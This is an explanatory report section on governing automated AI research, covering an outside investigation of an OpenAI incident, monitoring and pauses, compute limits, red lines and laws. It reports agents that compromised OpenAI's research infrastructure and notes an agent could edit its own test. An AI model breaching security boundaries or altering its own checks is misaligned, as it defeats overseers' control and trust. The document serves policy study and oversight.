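Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use of its models for the analysis. They could describe the broad scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI had the right to redact any other non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

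Critics argued that this wasn't an independent investigation as other industries use the term. OpenAI had set the limits, controlled the evidence and could decline to invite the same people next time. Some wanted something closer to US air-crash investigations, in which a neutral public body investigates and publishes its own findings.

The investigators partly concede the point about future invitations. They knew their report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and they write that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

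The critics are right about the terms, but OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fix weaknesses they had pointed out, and on the last visit they got nearly all the relevant transcripts. Their account of what the agents did therefore deserves considerable trust. It doesn't cover the subjects that the agreement excluded, including whether OpenAI's remedies will work. Six days is also far less than the months that outside auditors would have under AAL-2.

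The Decoder reports that in late July, before the investigation began, METR called for outside researchers to be able to run every model involved in such an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the behavior changed. Wijk and colleagues got most of the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but they couldn't run the main model or study its training. METR had accepted that a full investigation might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

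OpenAI gave deeper access to another team during the same weeks. Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring system with access to internal code, documentation and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, while the public got a shorter account. Companies may find it easier to give auditors access when most of the findings stay private, but outsiders can then check less for themselves.

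Longer engagements have since begun. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16 with four outside assessors, including METR. He welcomes them but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Auditors with that access could conduct comprehension audits, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company's commitment includes testing what its staff understand.

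## Proposals to slow, limit or stop automated research

One proposal would require a company to hold back whatever depends on a team's work if that team fails a comprehension audit. Other proposals would restrict a whole company, or every leading developer at once. Some would limit what agents may do, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent changes a model. Others would limit how fast research may run or set conditions under which it has to stop.

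| Restriction | Who would impose it | What would trigger it | How outsiders could see compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on agents' actions, such as human approval for changes to a model | The developer or a regulator | Nothing, because it always applies | Auditors compare permissions and approval records with what the agents did |
| Limits on speed, such as a cap on computing power for research | A government, or developers by agreement | AI reaching a set level of ability, such as writing all of a company's code | Auditors inside the company check what its computers are running |
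| Conditions for stopping | The developer, a government, or several developers together | A serious incident, a worrying test result or a failed audit | Computing power used for training falls sharply, if someone outside can measure it |

Speed limits and human approval each leave some risks unaddressed. An agent in a pipeline running at half speed can still edit its own test, and a pipeline can still move faster than governments can respond even when people approve every change.

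### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI voluntarily stopped some of its research. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training. (A container is a closed-off workspace in which a model can run code.) It then restored the service with significant restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

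Other research continued. Most of the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and look for evidence that the models were aligned.

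OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping individual jobs. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In June, by contrast, a run had continued because of uncertainty about the agents' message board.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a team with a fixed computing budget could run about 17% less research.

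On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra further, allowing it to run only in more secure research environments. Preliminary evidence had suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities as defined in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that fall.

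We can work out the relative sizes from these percentages. If Astra's original share was A and the other models' share was B, then 0.85 × 0.592A = 0.172B, so B was about 2.9 times A. Out of every 100 units of computing:

| | Before the restrictions | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The restrictions cut Astra's computing by more than half but total computing by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks researchers switched some of their training and experiments to other models, which matches what staff described. Some of the increase in other models' computing may instead have come from work resuming after the two-week pause, which had probably ended only days earlier. The figures cover only one week and only reinforcement learning.

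Whether this substitution is a problem depends on the limit's purpose. OpenAI wanted to keep a possibly dangerous model in a secure environment, and more work on other models didn't undermine that. The same restriction would have done very little to slow AI research. Researchers might even develop a better training method on another model during the restriction and apply it to Astra afterwards.

A limit meant to slow research therefore has to cover all of a company's models. It also helps to decide in advance where the freed computing power should go, because a company will find a use for computing power it has paid for. OpenAI suggests that debates about pace should include this question.

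### Red lines and what counts as approval

A red line is a limit that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if it is crossed. One of the best known comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and other countries. Their 2024 statement, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, rules out any AI that could copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance."

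This rule is harder to apply than it looks. In Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent keeps changes to a small model without asking anyone, but that model isn't the one the agent runs on, so the agent may not be improving "itself". The researcher who approved the flattery recipe after reading a one-page summary gave explicit approval, but not the informed approval that Bodkin and colleagues think the rule requires. Requiring "assistance" could rule out more than requiring "approval", because a person who only signs off on finished work may not have assisted with it.

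For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. The interviewees were split on whether red lines for automated research were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties.

One difficulty is choosing the threshold at which restrictions would apply. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but the more specific the threshold, the less closely it tracks the danger. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but there is no agreed way to measure it. One participant pointed out that even a compiler optimization might count.

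Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. One researcher at a leading company called this "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify. Participants worried that a threshold could take effect too early and block useful research, or too late to make a difference. One expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

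A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This trustworthiness matters because a company under pressure to release a model can more easily find reasons to reinterpret a flexible policy than a number everyone agreed on beforehand.

Field and colleagues report that almost all participants favored transparency-based measures, although only five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. Suggestions included requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. These reports would help governments decide when to act, but wouldn't slow automated research by themselves.

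The interviews are weak evidence about researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. They also gave their views before the incidents of 2026. The headline figures depend on interpretation too. According to the paper's summary, 20 of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but Bodkin and colleagues, using one of the paper's charts, count 14 who rated it a serious or primary risk.

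### Limits on computing power and newer models

Lifland and three co-authors offer more specific rules in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. They propose that the US government choose from four options:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training new models.
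- **Minimum allocations.** At least 70% of computing would go to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable.
- **A mandatory lag.** Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research.
- **A risk limit.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a set level.

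The minimum allocations would prevent the substitution seen at OpenAI, because moving work from one model to another wouldn't free up more computing for research. But companies could try other ways around them, such as selling computing to a customer who uses it to generate training data, then buying that data from the customer. To prevent this, the proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors with extensive access to each company would check how it used its computing.

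Auditors would also struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, since much work does both. For example, a method for learning from a weak teacher's unreliable labels, as in Anthropic's April experiment, could also help to train a stronger product. The proposed solution is to publish the code and results of everything that counts towards the 25%, so that a company that used this computing to make its models more capable would also help its competitors. However, companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to their real models.

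The nine-month lag restricts research more when models improve faster. Anthropic reports that the length of software task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the newest model can handle tasks about 4.8 times as long (2^(9/4)) as a nine-month-old model can. With a doubling time of seven months, closer to the older trend, the tasks would be only about 2.4 times as long. The lag also delays the point at which a very capable model could secretly influence the training of its successor. But someone would have to decide whether each use of a newer model counts as helping with research, including safety research.

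Lifland and colleagues consider a well-run risk limit the best option, because it would reward companies for making research safer as well as for slowing it down. Their example is a limit of 1% per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

This is close to the 40% they think the US could achieve while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. These are rough guesses, given for illustration. Under the formula, a fixed monthly limit would let the total risk rise to 66% if slower progress stretched the dangerous period to three years and each company used its full allowance. A government would have to lower the monthly limit for a longer slowdown to reduce the total risk.

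Nobody knows how to measure such a risk to within a percentage point, and companies would press assessors for favorable estimates. Lifland and colleagues also warn that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. A computing rule that applies equally to everyone is less precise, but it is also harder to misuse.

### Proposals to stop together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed capability checkpoints, which Bodkin and colleagues group with computing caps and mandatory lags as indirect measures. As the name suggests, a checkpoint would set conditions for further progress at a chosen level of ability. Like a red line, it would be difficult to apply because someone has to choose the level and test for it.

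Anthropic has also proposed a conditional pause. The company expects it would slow down or temporarily stop if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. This would require several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

The hardest part of a proposed halt is verifying that everyone has stopped. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment, and that a company that cheats could gain the lead over everyone who stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

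Anthropic's offer is weaker than an earlier promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's capacity to control them, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. Scientific American reports that some researchers suspect a business motive, because the call for a pause came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. This is a reason to want a promise that others can enforce, but it doesn't show that a verified pause would be a bad idea.

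On July 28, 2026, employees of several companies made a related request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but doesn't call for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

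thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes an estimate that about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening, including nearly 10% at Anthropic. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Among the critics, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found the letter decent but thought that it played down the danger.

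The Institute for Progress, a policy research organization, notes that the letter could cover many different policies. Its own version of pacing would define which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to serving customers, improving safety or strengthening society's defenses. Under this approach, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

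### What the law requires inside a company

The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York don't limit how fast a company can do research internally. Most of their relevant duties concern managing and disclosing risks.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, though Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how well those people must understand the systems. Most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to December 2027. The date matters little for research pipelines, because "high-risk" covers particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI research isn't one of them.

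The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties began to apply in August 2025 and, for the most capable models, include assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Toner and colleagues caution that the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

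California's law, SB 53, deals with internal use more directly. Since January 1, 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of these risk assessments and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

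A developer can comply with these laws without disclosing how much of its research AI leads or how often people intervene. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing reporting rules either don't cover internal research well or don't specify what to measure. They suggest standard reports to governments and auditors, and possibly placing independent supervisors inside some companies, much as the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure rules could backfire if company lawyers then stop staff from sharing information informally.

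The lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws want more than those laws provide. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on companies to coordinate, which they described as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Would limits make automated research safer?

The case for limits starts with the concern that AI research moves faster than the institutions around it. Chan and colleagues estimate that progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months if AI research became fully automated, returns on research effort continued at recent rates, and no other bottleneck appeared. At that pace, if a law took a year to pass, AI would advance as much in that year as it now does in ten. The estimate relies on limited data and simplified assumptions, but even a much smaller acceleration would leave less time to find and fix faults.

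Some defenses can't speed up as much as the threats they address. AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but people still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients. Slowing research would allow time for this and give researchers longer to study each generation of models before using it to build the next.

The main objection is that if the most careful company slows down, a less careful one may take the lead, and its models may be more dangerous. Altman has acknowledged that developers may need to slow down, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company fears doing so alone. A national limit would solve this problem among American companies but not between the United States and China.

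Lifland and colleagues reply that American companies could use their lead to work on safety. They put the lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. They add that racing ahead with poor security could give China better models to steal. Both points are reasonable, but the estimates could be wrong by several months, so a government would be taking a large risk by relying on them.

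Limits could also hold back safety research. OpenAI hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, and agents have already found ways to repair known faults in models. A ban on using the newest models for research would slow this work. But OpenAI concedes that it can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities, and Fortune reports that many safety experts share this doubt. Exempting safety research would help if auditors could distinguish it from other research. OpenAI set a simpler precedent when it gave safety and alignment work priority in moving Astra jobs to more secure environments.

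Delay also has drawbacks outside AI companies. The Institute for Progress points to new medicines and faster economic growth, which would arrive later. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could design rules that slow every company except a favored one.

Whether the benefits outweigh these costs depends on how far automation will go, which the experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about. If progress soon levels off, a strict limit today would sacrifice useful research to prevent something that would not have happened anyway, but if each generation of AI speeds up the next, waiting for clear evidence could leave no time to act. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that can do AI research would quickly master other fields. If it needed a lot of new data for each field, governments might have time to respond after AI research was automated but before the effects spread.

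A conditional limit should appeal to both sides because it restricts research only if AI reaches the agreed level. People who expect progress to stall would give up little by accepting it. But Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away evidence against its view, so the two sides might agree on a trigger and still disagree about whether AI had reached it. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify who would settle such disputes, but its own proposal doesn't name anyone.
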